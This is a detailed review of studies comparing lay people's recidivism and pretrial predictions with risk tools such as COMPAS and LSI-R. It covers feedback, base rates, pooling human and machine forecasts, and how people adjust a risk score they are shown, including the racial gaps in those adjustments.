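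The workers' errors also differed by the defendant's race, even when the vignettes did not mention it. For individual workers who were not shown race, Mallari and colleagues recalculated a false positive rate of 46.7% for black defendants and 31.1% for white ones, and a false negative rate of 31.1% for black defendants and 42.7% for white ones. COMPAS has a gap in the same direction. Part of the reason is that 57% of the black defendants in the sample reoffended according to the records, compared with 37% of the white ones. Anyone who predicts from criminal records will therefore flag more black defendants, including more of those who do not reoffend. Bansak notes that some researchers treat such a gap as evidence of bias, and others as a mathematical consequence of using one cut-off for groups with different risks.

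Biswas, Kolczynska and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data*, gave workers sets of Broward defendants balanced by race and by whether they had reoffended, and gave no feedback. The predictions were less accurate than in earlier surveys, but the error rates for black and white defendants were much closer together. Half the workers were black and half white, and both groups slightly favoured defendants of their own race. Biswas and colleagues attribute the closer error rates to both the balancing and the lack of feedback. The balancing probably mattered more. Mallari and colleagues also removed feedback but kept the original, unbalanced mix of defendants, and their workers still had false positive rates of 48.6% for black defendants and 37.8% for white ones.

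Mallari and colleagues also tested whether seeing a face changes people's predictions. They showed some of their 1,600 workers a race label, a photo, or both. Accuracy stayed between 61.9% and 62.6% in all four versions. When shown both, female workers were somewhat less likely to predict reoffending for black defendants, while male workers' predictions did not change significantly. The photos came from a research database and did not show the real defendants, so they could not have helped anyone predict, and the experiment did not test whether a judge learns anything from seeing the actual person.

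### Two facts were nearly enough

Dressel and Farid also fitted a simple linear formula to only two facts about each defendant, age and number of earlier convictions (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018). It predicted nearly as well as COMPAS. Their paper contrasts these two facts with the 137 features of COMPAS. The company disputes that count, but the result is striking even if COMPAS uses only six.

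It also helps explain why untrained people did so well. The vignettes contained little besides these two facts, and most people can guess that a 20-year-old with several convictions is more likely to be re-arrested than a 50-year-old with none. Bansak fitted more elaborate models to seven facts from the vignettes, and they too were right only about two thirds of the time. Age and record had the most predictive power, followed by the charge. He leaves open whether re-arrest is hard to predict or the data lack other facts that matter. The answer affects how much judges could hope to improve on a score.

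The Verge reported that the company called the paper "highly misleading" and argued that COMPAS meets the usual standard for risk tools, an AUC of 0.70. The crowd also met that standard, with an AUC of 0.709 when Bansak ranked defendants by the share of workers who voted yes.

Bansak's own objection is that yes-or-no accuracy ignores differences in probability, and a court may want to know whether a defendant's risk is 20% or 45%. If we read the share of yes votes as a probability, the crowd was overconfident, with too many votes close to unanimous. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.240, while a standard regression on the same facts scored between 0.203 and 0.222 in repeated samples. The crowd's forecasts were barely better than giving every defendant the same 48% chance, which would have scored about 0.25. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never offered the vote shares as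 probabilities, but he rejects their statement that the results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction".

### Taking the feedback away

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the original design had made the task unusually easy for people. They varied the feedback, the base rate and the amount of information. In their experiments, 645 workers judged 50 cases each and gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The scale had 30 points and left out exactly 50%, so every answer could also count as a yes or a no. A bonus based on the Brier score rewarded workers for reporting what they believed.

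The cases came from four datasets. Two used the 1,000 Broward defendants, one with any re-arrest as the outcome and the other with only violent re-arrest. The other two covered 311 people under correctional supervision in a midwestern state and 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern state. Both groups had scores from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a risk tool that rates ten areas of a person's life, including criminal history, friends and drug use. In the midwestern group, 29% were re-arrested, and in the southwestern group, 9% returned to incarceration.

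The table gives the share of correct predictions for the Broward defendants. The statistical model is a logistic regression that Lin and colleagues fitted to the facts in the vignettes. The figures for workers with feedback cover only their last ten answers, after they had time to learn. The bottom row follows from the base rates.

| Who predicts | Any re-arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent re-arrest (base rate 11%) |
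|---|---|---|
| Workers without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Workers with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Statistical model | 68% | 89% |
| "No re-arrest" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

The first column largely reproduces the 2018 result, and feedback makes little difference there. Mallari and colleagues also found little difference with yes-or-no answers. Their workers were right 61.7% of the time with feedback and 62.5% without it.

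In the second column, feedback matters a great deal. Workers without it were wrong in 40% of their answers. Only 11% of the defendants had a violent re-arrest, so at least 29 of every 100 answers must have been false positives, even if the workers missed every violent re-arrest. Lin and colleagues told all the workers the base rate, repeatedly and in plain figures, but the workers still overestimated the risk. Those who saw the outcome after each case learned the base rate from experience and gradually predicted fewer re-arrests. When about half the defendants are re-arrested, there is much less to learn, because someone who predicts re-arrest about half the time is already close to the base rate.

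In the two LSI-R datasets, workers were also less accurate than the tool and the statistical model, and the gap was again larger without feedback.

Judges rarely get this kind of feedback and may never learn what happened to the people they released. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could have judges write down their risk estimates and later show them the outcomes. The researchers expect this to correct a tendency to overestimate risk, but think it would be harder to improve how well judges rank defendants by risk.

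The drop to 60% shows that people handle base rates badly, but their judgements may still contain useful information. A worker who overestimates every probability may still know which defendants are riskier.

### Ten more facts

Lin and colleagues also tested whether people predict better with more information. In the two LSI-R datasets, some workers saw only age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw "enriched" vignettes, which gave age and sex and then one sentence on each of the tool's ten risk factors, in random order. One sentence might say that the person "has a serious drinking problem that interferes with work".

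The extra facts made little or no difference to the accuracy of the workers or the statistical model, but accuracy is a poor test here. Suppose a model that uses only a man's age and record gives him a 15% chance of re-arrest, and a model that also uses information about his drinking gives him 35%. Both predict "no re-arrest", so they are right or wrong together, even if the second model's estimate is much better. When the base rate is low, nearly everyone's risk is below 50%, so almost any new fact will leave the prediction unchanged.

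The AUC does reflect such differences, because it depends on whether the man with the drinking problem moves above others in the ranking. Lin and colleagues computed it for each worker separately and averaged the results. They included only workers who received no feedback, because the others kept changing how they used the scale as they learned. The average worker ranked people less well than the LSI-R did, and less well than COMPAS in the Broward data. With the short vignettes, though, workers generally did about as well as a statistical model given the same few facts. Adding the ten risk factors raised the model's AUC, while the workers' AUC improved little or not at all.

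Lin and colleagues also measured what share of the people who later reoffended were in the half of the group that each forecaster ranked as riskiest. A random ranking would put 50% of them there. The figures with enriched vignettes were as follows.

| Who ranks | Probation, southwestern state | Supervision, midwestern state |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without feedback | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
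| Statistical model | 80% | 66% |

The probation result is the stronger of the two. Only about 90 people in the midwestern dataset were re-arrested, so the five-point gap between the workers and the LSI-R is a difference of four or five people.

The workers did about as well with the extra sentences as without them, so they gained little from facts that a regression could use. This counts against the idea that a human adds something by knowing more than the formula, since a relevant fact is of little use to someone who cannot weigh it. But these were lay people working quickly. Mallari and colleagues expected workers on a very similar task to need about ten minutes for 50 defendants, or 12 seconds each. A judge who has seen hundreds of cases may or may not weigh a drinking problem better than these workers did.

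Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the findings of Lin and colleagues. It added that, across current analyses, neither people nor algorithms come close to perfect prediction.

### What the vignettes leave out

Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom had spent much of their careers developing and studying risk tools, argue that the 2018 experiment gave lay people an unfair advantage. Nearly every fact in the vignettes was a known predictor of reoffending, whereas a real file also contains material about family, health, money, self-esteem and the victim's experience. Much of that material predicts little, and some may mislead. Choosing the relevant facts in advance itself improves human judgement, and research on violence prediction has found that people do better with a checklist of risk factors than without one. Holsinger and colleagues also argue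 that the feedback gave each worker the equivalent of years of experience.

Lin and colleagues' results support the point about feedback, at least where base rates are low. Their experiments did not test the point about noise, because even the enriched vignettes contained only facts that belong in a risk tool. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that later studies will include irrelevant and distracting material.

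Holsinger and colleagues also suspect that some workers had a background in criminal justice or looked up the best predictors online to win the $5 bonus. This is possible, since nobody asked the workers about their training, but it probably didn't make much difference, given how many missed the bonus.

Vignettes leave out useful details as well as distractions. For example, the workers might read that a man was charged with battery but not whether he threatened to come back, and they could not ask questions. The vignettes may therefore make people look better or worse than they would with a full file, and we can't tell which from the experiments. The workers also did not have to make any decisions. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) makes this point about studies with lay participants in general, though it adds that their accuracy can arguably serve as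 a benchmark for experts.

The more basic limit is that these experiments do not test whether a person who has the score can improve on it. The workers did not see the COMPAS or LSI-R score, so the experiments only compare human predictions with algorithmic ones. They also had no private information, since everything they read about a defendant came from records that a formula could also use.

The 2018 figures offer slight evidence, however, that the crowd's predictions may add information to those of COMPAS. According to Dartmouth, the two made the same prediction for 692 of the 1,000 defendants. The crowd was correct for 670 defendants and COMPAS for 652, so both must have been right for 507 and both wrong for 185. Only the crowd was right for another 163, and only COMPAS for the remaining 145. COMPAS was therefore right 73% of the time when the crowd agreed with it, but only 47% of the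 time when the crowd disagreed.

So the crowd's vote contained information missing from COMPAS's yes-or-no prediction. But that prediction is much cruder than the full score. With the cut-off ProPublica used, a 5 and a 10 both count as a yes, so the crowd may only have been separating defendants whom the full score already separates. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) examined the question further by combining human predictions with those of COMPAS.

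## Pooling independent human and machine predictions

Two forecasters can be equally accurate and still be wrong about different people. If the Broward workers and COMPAS made different mistakes, using both might be more accurate than using either one. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Sarah Tan, Julius Adebayo, Kori Inkpen and Ece Kamar looked for such a gain by reusing the answers Dressel and Farid had collected about 1,000 defendants. They checked whether the workers and COMPAS were right about the same people.

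### Overlapping mistakes

Tan and colleagues first built a human score comparable to the COMPAS score. For each defendant, they averaged the yes-or-no answers of the 20 workers and rescaled the result to ten points, so a defendant whom 14 workers expected to reoffend scored 7. They treated a score of 5 or more, from either the workers or COMPAS, as a prediction of re-arrest.

The correlation between the human score and COMPAS was 0.52, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores from the second group of workers, who knew the defendant's race, correlated at 0.93 with those from the first, so random answers don't explain the low correlation with COMPAS. The crowd consistently rated some defendants differently from COMPAS. The number of earlier convictions best predicted both scores, followed by age. The workers gave more weight than COMPAS did to convictions and to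 whether the charge was a felony.

| Who was right | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS | 16.2% |
| Only the workers | 15.9% |
| Neither | 18.9% |

These shares differ slightly from those implied by Dartmouth's figures, perhaps because Tan and colleagues counted a 10–10 tie among the workers as a prediction of re-arrest.

Someone who always knew whether to believe COMPAS or the workers would be right about every defendant except those both got wrong, or 81.1% of defendants. That is 16 points higher than COMPAS alone, which was right about 65.2%. But this ceiling is a poor guide to what anyone could achieve, because replacing the workers with a coin flip, which carries no information about the defendants, would raise it. The coin would correctly predict half of the 34.8% of defendants whom COMPAS gets wrong, so a perfect chooser between COMPAS and the coin would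 reach 65.2 + 17.4 = 82.6%.

The ceiling is high whenever two forecasters disagree often, whatever the reason. To reach it, the chooser has to know who is right in each disagreement. With yes-or-no predictions, one forecaster has predicted re-arrest and the other has not, so the chooser has to correctly predict whether the police will re-arrest each defendant on whom the forecasters disagree. COMPAS was right in almost exactly half of those cases.

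### People predicted re-arrest more often

Tan and colleagues also found that the workers were correct for 68% of the defendants who reoffended, compared with 62% for COMPAS. Among those who did not reoffend, the workers were correct for 64% and COMPAS for 69%.

This pattern would appear even if the workers were merely more willing to predict re-arrest, so it does not show that people are good at recognising dangerous defendants and the algorithm at recognising safe ones. Lowering the COMPAS cut-off would have the same effect without adding any information.

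The figures fit this explanation. About 48% of the defendants reoffended, so the percentages imply that the workers predicted re-arrest for about 513 defendants in 1,000 and COMPAS for about 459. Allowing for rounding, the workers made about 29 more correct predictions of re-arrest and 26 more false positives, a nearly even split. The workers and COMPAS also had almost the same AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off. So the difference by outcome gives no reason to trust people about defendants who will reoffend and the algorithm about those who will not.

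### Combining the two scores

The correlation of 0.52 still left room for a combined score to do better. Tan and colleagues tried several combinations. The simplest was a weighted average of the two scores. Another used a model to predict re-arrest from both scores, along with facts about the defendant and the workers who had judged the case. A third kind of model predicted which score to believe and used that one. They trained each model on 80% of the defendants, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits.

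The table gives average AUCs for the workers who were not told the defendant's race. The right-hand column comes from separate models for the roughly one third of defendants on whom the workers and COMPAS disagreed.

| Basis of the prediction | All defendants | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Human score | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Case facts | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Case facts and COMPAS score | 0.71 | 0.51 |
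| Case facts and human score | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| One of the two scores, picked at random | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Best combination of both scores | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Across all defendants, the weighted average was the best combination. It ranked people slightly better than either score alone, but its AUC was only 0.02 higher than the human score's, and results typically varied by about 0.03 from one test to the next. A perfect chooser would have had an AUC of 0.85. The weighted average was no better at yes-or-no predictions. These results are weak evidence that the crowd adds a little to the full ten-point COMPAS score, not only to a yes-or-no version of it.

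Where the workers and COMPAS disagreed, the best combination used both scores and the case facts, and had an AUC of 0.60. Without COMPAS, the AUC was 0.59, and with the case facts alone it was 0.52, so the human score seems to have helped more than COMPAS did. This may seem surprising, because the workers knew only the facts in the vignette about each defendant. They may have drawn on general knowledge, such as what a given charge usually involves, which a model trained on about 250 cases has little data to learn. The difference may also be due to chance, since each test covered only about 65 people and the results varied by about 0.07.

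Tan and colleagues then compared the defendants in each group. The cases that the workers and COMPAS both got right were usually easy. Defendants whom both correctly expected to reoffend had 7.9 earlier convictions on average, and those whom both correctly expected not to had 0.34 and were about ten years older.

Defendants with a high COMPAS score and a low human score mostly had no earlier convictions, while those with a low COMPAS score and a high human score tended to be over 32, with two to five convictions. This pattern would make sense if the workers gave more weight to the record and COMPAS gave more relative weight to age. A 40-year-old with three convictions would then get a higher score from the workers than from COMPAS.

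But we can only use this pattern to predict which way the human and machine predictions will disagree. The 40-year-olds with three convictions who reoffended looked much like those who did not, so we could not tell from age or record which prediction was right. The defendants for whom both predictions were wrong had no distinctive features either.

Tan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results, including the small sample and the workers' lack of expertise. They also think the seven facts in the vignettes were probably too few, so their study provides little evidence about judges who have private information.

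Computer scientists have developed better methods for training a chooser, called "learning to defer". In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) describe training a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether to use the classifier's prediction or ask a human. Joint training lets the classifier be fitted mainly to cases that the human handles badly. They proved that even when a linear classifier and a linear rejector exist that would together make no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find a pair that does even slightly better than guessing, unless NP and RP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. They also offer an exact method for problems of moderate size and a faster approximate one.

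Better training probably would not have helped the Broward models, though. The rejector's only input is the recorded facts, so it can learn when to defer to the human only if those facts identify the cases in which the human predicts better, even if the human does so by using private information. Tan and colleagues found nothing in the record that identified those cases.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

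In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler approach that needs no data on when the person or the machine tends to be right. A person and a machine each make a prediction without seeing the other's. If they agree, their shared answer is final. If they disagree, a second person makes an independent prediction that decides the case.

For the 40-year-old with three convictions, the machine predicts no re-arrest and the first person predicts re-arrest. A second person reads the file and predicts no re-arrest, so that becomes the final prediction. If the first person had agreed with the machine, nobody would have consulted the second. In either case, at least one person agrees with the final prediction.

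Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *m* the chance that the machine is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the tree gives the right answer is

*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the machine are both right. The second covers cases in which both people are right and the machine is wrong. The third covers cases in which the machine and the second person are right and the first person is wrong.

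Suppose each person is right 62% of the time, like the average Broward worker, and the machine 65% of the time, like COMPAS. Out of 1,000 defendants, the first person and the machine are both right on 403, both wrong on 133, and disagree on the other 464. A second person decides those 464 and is right on 62% of them, or 288. This procedure is therefore right on 691 defendants, 41 more than the machine alone, and takes 1,464 human judgements. A majority vote of three people, with the third voting only to break a tie, would be right on 677 and take 2,471 judgements.

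Berger and colleagues tested the tree on the Broward workers' answers. They replaced COMPAS with their own regression on age and number of earlier offences, fitted to the 6,214 defendants the workers had not judged. For each defendant, they tried every pairing of first and second worker and averaged the results. The tree was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the regression alone, so adding human judgements made the final predictions worse.

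The tree also beat the human vote but not the machine in five other datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos and world events. Its gain over the vote was largest for one set of skin images, at 10.4 points, and smallest for re-arrest.

The gain was smaller than in the worked example, which assumed unrelated mistakes. The Broward workers all read the same few facts, and the same facts misled many of them. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a vote of 20 workers who were each right 62% of the time would have been right more than 80% of the time, but the actual vote was right 67% of the time. The workers' mistakes also overlapped with the machine's. In the other five datasets, a person's answers were more like other people's than like the machine's, but in the re-arrest data they were slightly more like the machine's. This is unsurprising, since the people and the regression both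 relied mainly on age and criminal record.

Berger and colleagues calculated that when people's answers are closely correlated with each other and with the machine's, no combination of human and machine accuracy allows the tree to beat both the machine and the human vote. Similarly, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that methods that combine answers according to each side's confidence cannot beat the better of the two forecasters when correlation is above a certain threshold.

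Pooling has worked for predicting the results of neuroscience experiments. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes a study in which combining human experts' predictions with those of language models could improve accuracy, even though the models outperformed the experts. This required that both sides' confidence track their accuracy and that they make different kinds of mistakes. The Broward crowd met neither condition well, since Bansak found that it was overconfident, and its mistakes overlapped with the machine's.

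Even if it doesn't improve accuracy, the tree lets a court choose which kind of mistake to avoid. The machine produces a probability of re-arrest, and the court can set the cut-off at which this counts as a prediction of re-arrest. With a very high cut-off, the machine almost never predicts re-arrest, so both people have to predict it for the final prediction to be re-arrest. That reduces false positives and increases false negatives. A very low cut-off has the opposite effect, because one person's prediction of re-arrest is then enough.

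The people might also be better than the average worker. Berger, Andersen and colleagues (*In search for complementarity*, 2024) applied the tree to deepfakes, skin tumours and recidivism. They reported that with high-performing people it can beat both the algorithm and a human-only version of the tree, which they attribute to skilled people disagreeing with the algorithm in the right cases.

For re-arrest, those people are hard to identify. Each Broward worker judged only 50 defendants, and a worker whose true accuracy is 62% could score from about 48% to 76% on 50 cases through luck alone. Most of the spread between the best and worst workers could therefore be chance, and a court that picked the top scorers would pick many who were just lucky. Ranking judges would require the kind of record that Lin and colleagues propose.

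### Pooling compared with advice

Courts usually give the judge the score as advice rather than pooling predictions in this way. A second study, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with advice in ten datasets, one of them on re-arrest. The re-arrest data came from an experiment in Pennsylvania in which lay people made a prediction, saw a statistical model's prediction and could then change their answer. The re-arrest comparison covered 1,983 cases, and the model was correct in about 67% of them.

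The tree was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than people with advice (95% interval 4.6 to 7.1). It required a second person in the 38% of cases where the first person and the model disagreed, for an average of 1.38 people per case. Some of the tree's advantage may come from using more people. The study did not test how accurate people with advice would be if they could also consult a colleague.

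The gain depended on the first person's skill. Berger and colleagues divided the Pennsylvania participants into thirds by accuracy without advice. The tree beat advice by 11.5 points when the first person came from the lowest third and by about 3 points for the middle third. For the top third, the difference was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So replacing advice with a tree would help most in courts whose decision-makers predict badly on their own.

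To find out why the tree did better, Berger and colleagues looked at how each method settled disagreements, averaging over all ten datasets. When the machine was right and the person had first disagreed, people with advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the machine was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The second person in the tree, who had not committed to an answer, agreed with the machine in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong.

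Berger and colleagues conclude that people given advice do not tell good advice from bad well enough and take too little of it. Judging by the averages, the tree seems to fix mainly the second problem. People with advice accepted 34% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, a difference of 14 points. In the tree, the second person sided with 71% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones, a difference of 18 points. The second person was not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but sided with the machine far more often, and the machine was usually right.

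Going by the averages, people and the machine would disagree in about 340 of every 1,000 cases, and the machine would be right in about 210 of those and wrong in 130. People with advice would be right in about 175 of the 340, and the tree in about 210. But always following the machine would also give about 210 correct predictions. On these rough figures, the tree makes up for the accuracy people lose by resisting good advice and adds little beyond that. In some datasets, though, people with advice did better than the machine alone.

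The Pennsylvania result may not carry over to a courtroom, because nobody in the experiment served as a tie-breaker. Berger and colleagues built the trees afterwards from predictions that people had made separately. A real second judge would know that the case had come to her because a colleague and the machine disagreed, and might treat it differently.

The people who were given the model's advice had also made their own prediction before they saw it, which may have made them reluctant to change their answer. A judge who sees the score in the file at the start of a hearing has no earlier answer to defend, so anchoring on the score may be the bigger danger.

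## Pretrial predictions by people who were shown the score

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), the first of their three online experiments on pretrial cases, Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed people a risk score and asked them for their own forecast. The lay people in the Broward experiments never saw the tool's score. In most versions of Green and Chen's experiments, the score was on the screen from the start, as it might be in a judge's file, so their experiments are the most direct laboratory test of whether people improve on a pretrial score they can see.

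### With and without the score

The defendants came from a US Department of Justice dataset of felony cases in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Green and Chen kept the 47,141 black and white defendants who had been released before trial, so they knew how every case had turned out. Police re-arrested 15.0% of these defendants before trial, and 20.3% missed court. Green and Chen counted either outcome as a violation, so participants were predicting re-arrest or a missed court date, and the base rate was 29.8%.

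The researchers trained their own machine-learning model rather than using the PSA or COMPAS. The model used five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions, and whether they had missed court before. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to that of the tools courts use. The researchers rounded its forecasts to the nearest 10%.

The 554 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each read short profiles of 25 defendants and chose a probability of violation for each one, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The profiles gave the five facts the model used, plus race and gender, which it did not. Of the participants, 304 chosen at random also saw the score, and the other 250 did not.

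Everyone earned $2, plus up to 8 cents per forecast depending on a reward of 1 − (forecast − outcome)², which is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. A forecast of 30% gets a reward of 0.91 if the defendant does not commit a violation and 0.51 if he does. As in Lin and colleagues' study, the rule rewarded people for reporting what they believed, and the tutorial explained this.

| Who predicts | Average reward | False positive rate (50% cut-off) |
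|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped, but people who saw it still did worse than the score alone. They copied it in 40.8% of their forecasts, raised it in 26.9% and lowered it in 32.3%. On their own 25 cases, 64% of them earned less than they would have by always copying the score, and 24% earned more, some no doubt by luck. Of the 156 who described their method, about half started from the score and adjusted it, and 37% formed their own view first. The ten who said they always copied the score had the highest average reward, 0.81.

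Someone who knew nothing about the defendants and answered 30% every time would have earned a reward of about 0.791, slightly more than the people who had the score. The score's own predictions would have earned only about 0.016 more than that. Much of the score's benefit to participants may therefore have come from moving their forecasts closer to the base rate. Without it, they often guessed far too high. When their average forecast for a defendant was clearly above the score, it was 25 points too high on average relative to the score, and when it was clearly below, it was 11 points too low. Lin and colleagues had also found that people overestimate risk when most defendants are not re-arrested.

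### Bad adjustments can still contain information

Green and Chen found no evidence that any strategy let people outperform the score. People's adjustments could still have added information to it, because a person can adjust in the right direction but by too much.

Suppose the score is 30% for a group of defendants, and a participant raises half of them to 50% and lowers the other half to 10%. If 35% of the first half and 25% of the second half go on to commit a violation, she has noticed a real difference, but she moved each forecast by 20 percentage points when the difference justified only five. Her average reward is 0.77, against 0.79 for the score. Shrinking her adjustments to five points would raise her average reward slightly above the score's. We can't tell from the averages in the table whether Green and Chen's participants were like her or were adjusting at random.

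There is good reason to doubt that people added much, though. Apart from race and gender, they had only the facts that the model had used, so at best they could process those facts differently. The model had learned from about 38,000 cases how those facts relate to violations.

Race could not have helped much, because black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to commit a violation. Gender might have helped a little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that tools that treat women like men may overestimate women's risk. But nobody in the experiment had an affidavit, or anything else a judge might learn from the particular case, so the experiment tests how well people use a score and provides almost no evidence about the value of private information.

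### Different ways of showing the score

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, also published in 2019, Green and Chen tested whether people would predict better if they saw the score in a different way. They recruited 1,156 new participants and used the same data, a nearly identical model and a new sample of 300 defendants, 32.3% of whom had committed a violation. Each participant made forecasts for 40 defendants under one of six conditions.

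| Condition | What participants saw | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No score | The profile only | 0.750 |
| Score shown | The profile and the score together | 0.774 |
| Score filled in | The same, with the score already entered as the answer | No clear difference from "score shown" |
| Explanation | The same as "score shown", plus the facts that pushed the score up or down | No clear difference from "score shown" |
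| Predict first | The profile, then the score after a first forecast, with a chance to revise | 0.782 |
| Feedback | The profile and the score, then the real outcome after each forecast | 0.751 |
| Score alone | No person involved | 0.803 |

Participants did worse than the score alone in every condition. They did best when they predicted before seeing the score, but answering 30% every time would have earned practically the same, about 0.781. Groups that copied the score more often generally did better. Another 732 participants forecast loan defaults under the same six conditions, and the conditions ranked in nearly the same order, so the pattern does not seem specific to crime.

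Predicting first may have helped mainly by teaching people what a sensible forecast looks like. Before they saw a defendant's score, participants in this condition had the same information about him as the no-score group, yet their first forecasts earned 0.772, compared with 0.750 for that group, and improved over the 40 cases. So about two thirds of the total gain came before they saw the score for the case at hand. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalyses a later re-arrest experiment, suggests that predicting first can improve how people rely on a tool without necessarily helping them recognise when its prediction is better than their own.

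The explanations were meant to keep people from double-counting facts already included in the score. A participant who can see that a long record raised the score has less reason to raise it again for the same record. But the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy.

Feedback made the forecasts worse, which is surprising, since it had helped workers in Lin and colleagues' study predict violent re-arrest. Here, participants copied the score in 42.9% of their first forecasts but in only about 26% of the later ones, and their answers moved toward 0% and 100%. Every outcome they saw was a yes or a no, and many seem to have started making yes-or-no forecasts. Such forecasts earn less on average under the Brier rule. If a defendant has a 30% chance of a violation, a forecast of 0% earns an average of 0.70, and a forecast of 30% earns 0.79.

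The two studies also measured different things. Lin and colleagues counted correct yes-or-no predictions. Few defendants in their study were re-arrested for a violent crime, so people who shifted toward answering "no" were usually right. Feedback that teaches people the base rate can raise this count and still make their probability estimates worse.

### Knowing when to trust the score

A person who can't predict better than the score on average might still be useful if she knew when it was likely to be wrong. Green and Chen found no sign that participants knew this. Participants who were more confident did no better in any pretrial condition, and in the 2019 experiment with 554 participants they did slightly worse. People's ratings of the tool's accuracy did not correspond to how well it had done on the cases they saw. They also did not rely on it more in the cases where it turned out to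 be accurate, and in three of the five conditions with a score they relied on it less in those cases.

Some of these tests were very hard to pass. Participants outside the feedback condition never learned the outcomes, so they had little basis for judging their own accuracy or the tool's. Relying on the score in the right cases was even harder, because it required people to predict the outcome better than the score did from the same facts, as did choosing between COMPAS and the Broward workers. Participants could partly predict when the score would be close to the outcome, since a forecast of 10% is usually closer than one of 50%, but they could predict little beyond that.

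Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame poor results on human bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best response. By their count, only 10 of 39 studies that claimed to find such bias in AI-assisted decisions met this standard.

The main accuracy result holds up fairly well against this objection, since anyone shown the score could have matched its accuracy by copying it. The finding that people cannot spot the tool's mistakes is weaker evidence of a human failing, because the profiles may have contained nothing that would reveal the mistakes. That finding is still a problem for courts that count on judges to catch a tool's errors, an expectation that Green and Chen criticise.

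### Different adjustments for black and white defendants

In *Disparate Interactions*, participants copied the score equally often for defendants of both races, but when they changed it, they adjusted it in different directions for the two groups.

| Response to the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Copied it | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lowered it | 29.2% | 37.2% |

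Green and Chen describe the first row as a 36.4% higher chance of an upward adjustment. The average forecast was 2.4 points above the score for black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants, a small difference in risk of 2.6 points.

Green and Chen also compared people who saw the score with people who did not. Where the score was higher than the no-score group's average forecast, seeing the score moved forecasts 68% of the way toward it for black defendants and 54% of the way for white defendants. That raised the average forecast by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. The difference of about one point was statistically significant when they analysed each forecast separately, but not when they averaged the forecasts for each defendant. Where the score was lower, seeing it lowered forecasts about equally for black and white defendants.

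The gap in adjustments seems to come mostly from criminal records. Participants tended to raise the score for younger defendants, for those charged with violence, and for those with more arrests and convictions or a missed court date. The model already included all of these factors, so participants were in effect counting them twice. Black defendants had longer records on average, so double counting hurt them more. Once Green and Chen controlled for these factors, race was not significantly related to the adjustments. Race was, however, significantly related to how much a higher score raised participants' predictions.

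Seeing the score made people's forecasts more accurate overall for both black and white defendants, closing about 59% of the gap between unaided people and the score in each group. But people who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

The racial gap in adjustments also depended on how people saw the score. In the experiment with six conditions, the gap was 2.3 points when participants simply saw the score and 4.1 points when they also got feedback. When they predicted before seeing the score, it fell to 0.6 points, which was not quite statistically significant. The racial gap in how much a higher score raised people's forecasts also shrank a great deal, but that comparison is less reliable because Green and Chen used different baselines. For people who predicted first, they measured the increase from each person's own first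 forecast, and for everyone else they measured it from the average forecast of the no-score group.

### From predictions to decisions

When judges decide whom to release, a score might affect both how much risk they see and how they weigh that risk against a defendant's liberty. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate these effects. Of its 2,140 lay participants, 1,040 worked on pretrial cases and the rest on applications for home improvement loans.

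About a quarter of the participants forecast risk, and the others decided whether to release or detain each defendant. Only some people in each group saw the score. Nobody did both tasks, because asking people for a forecast would have drawn their attention to risk. Green and Chen used the forecasters' average for each defendant to estimate how risky he seemed to the people deciding about him.

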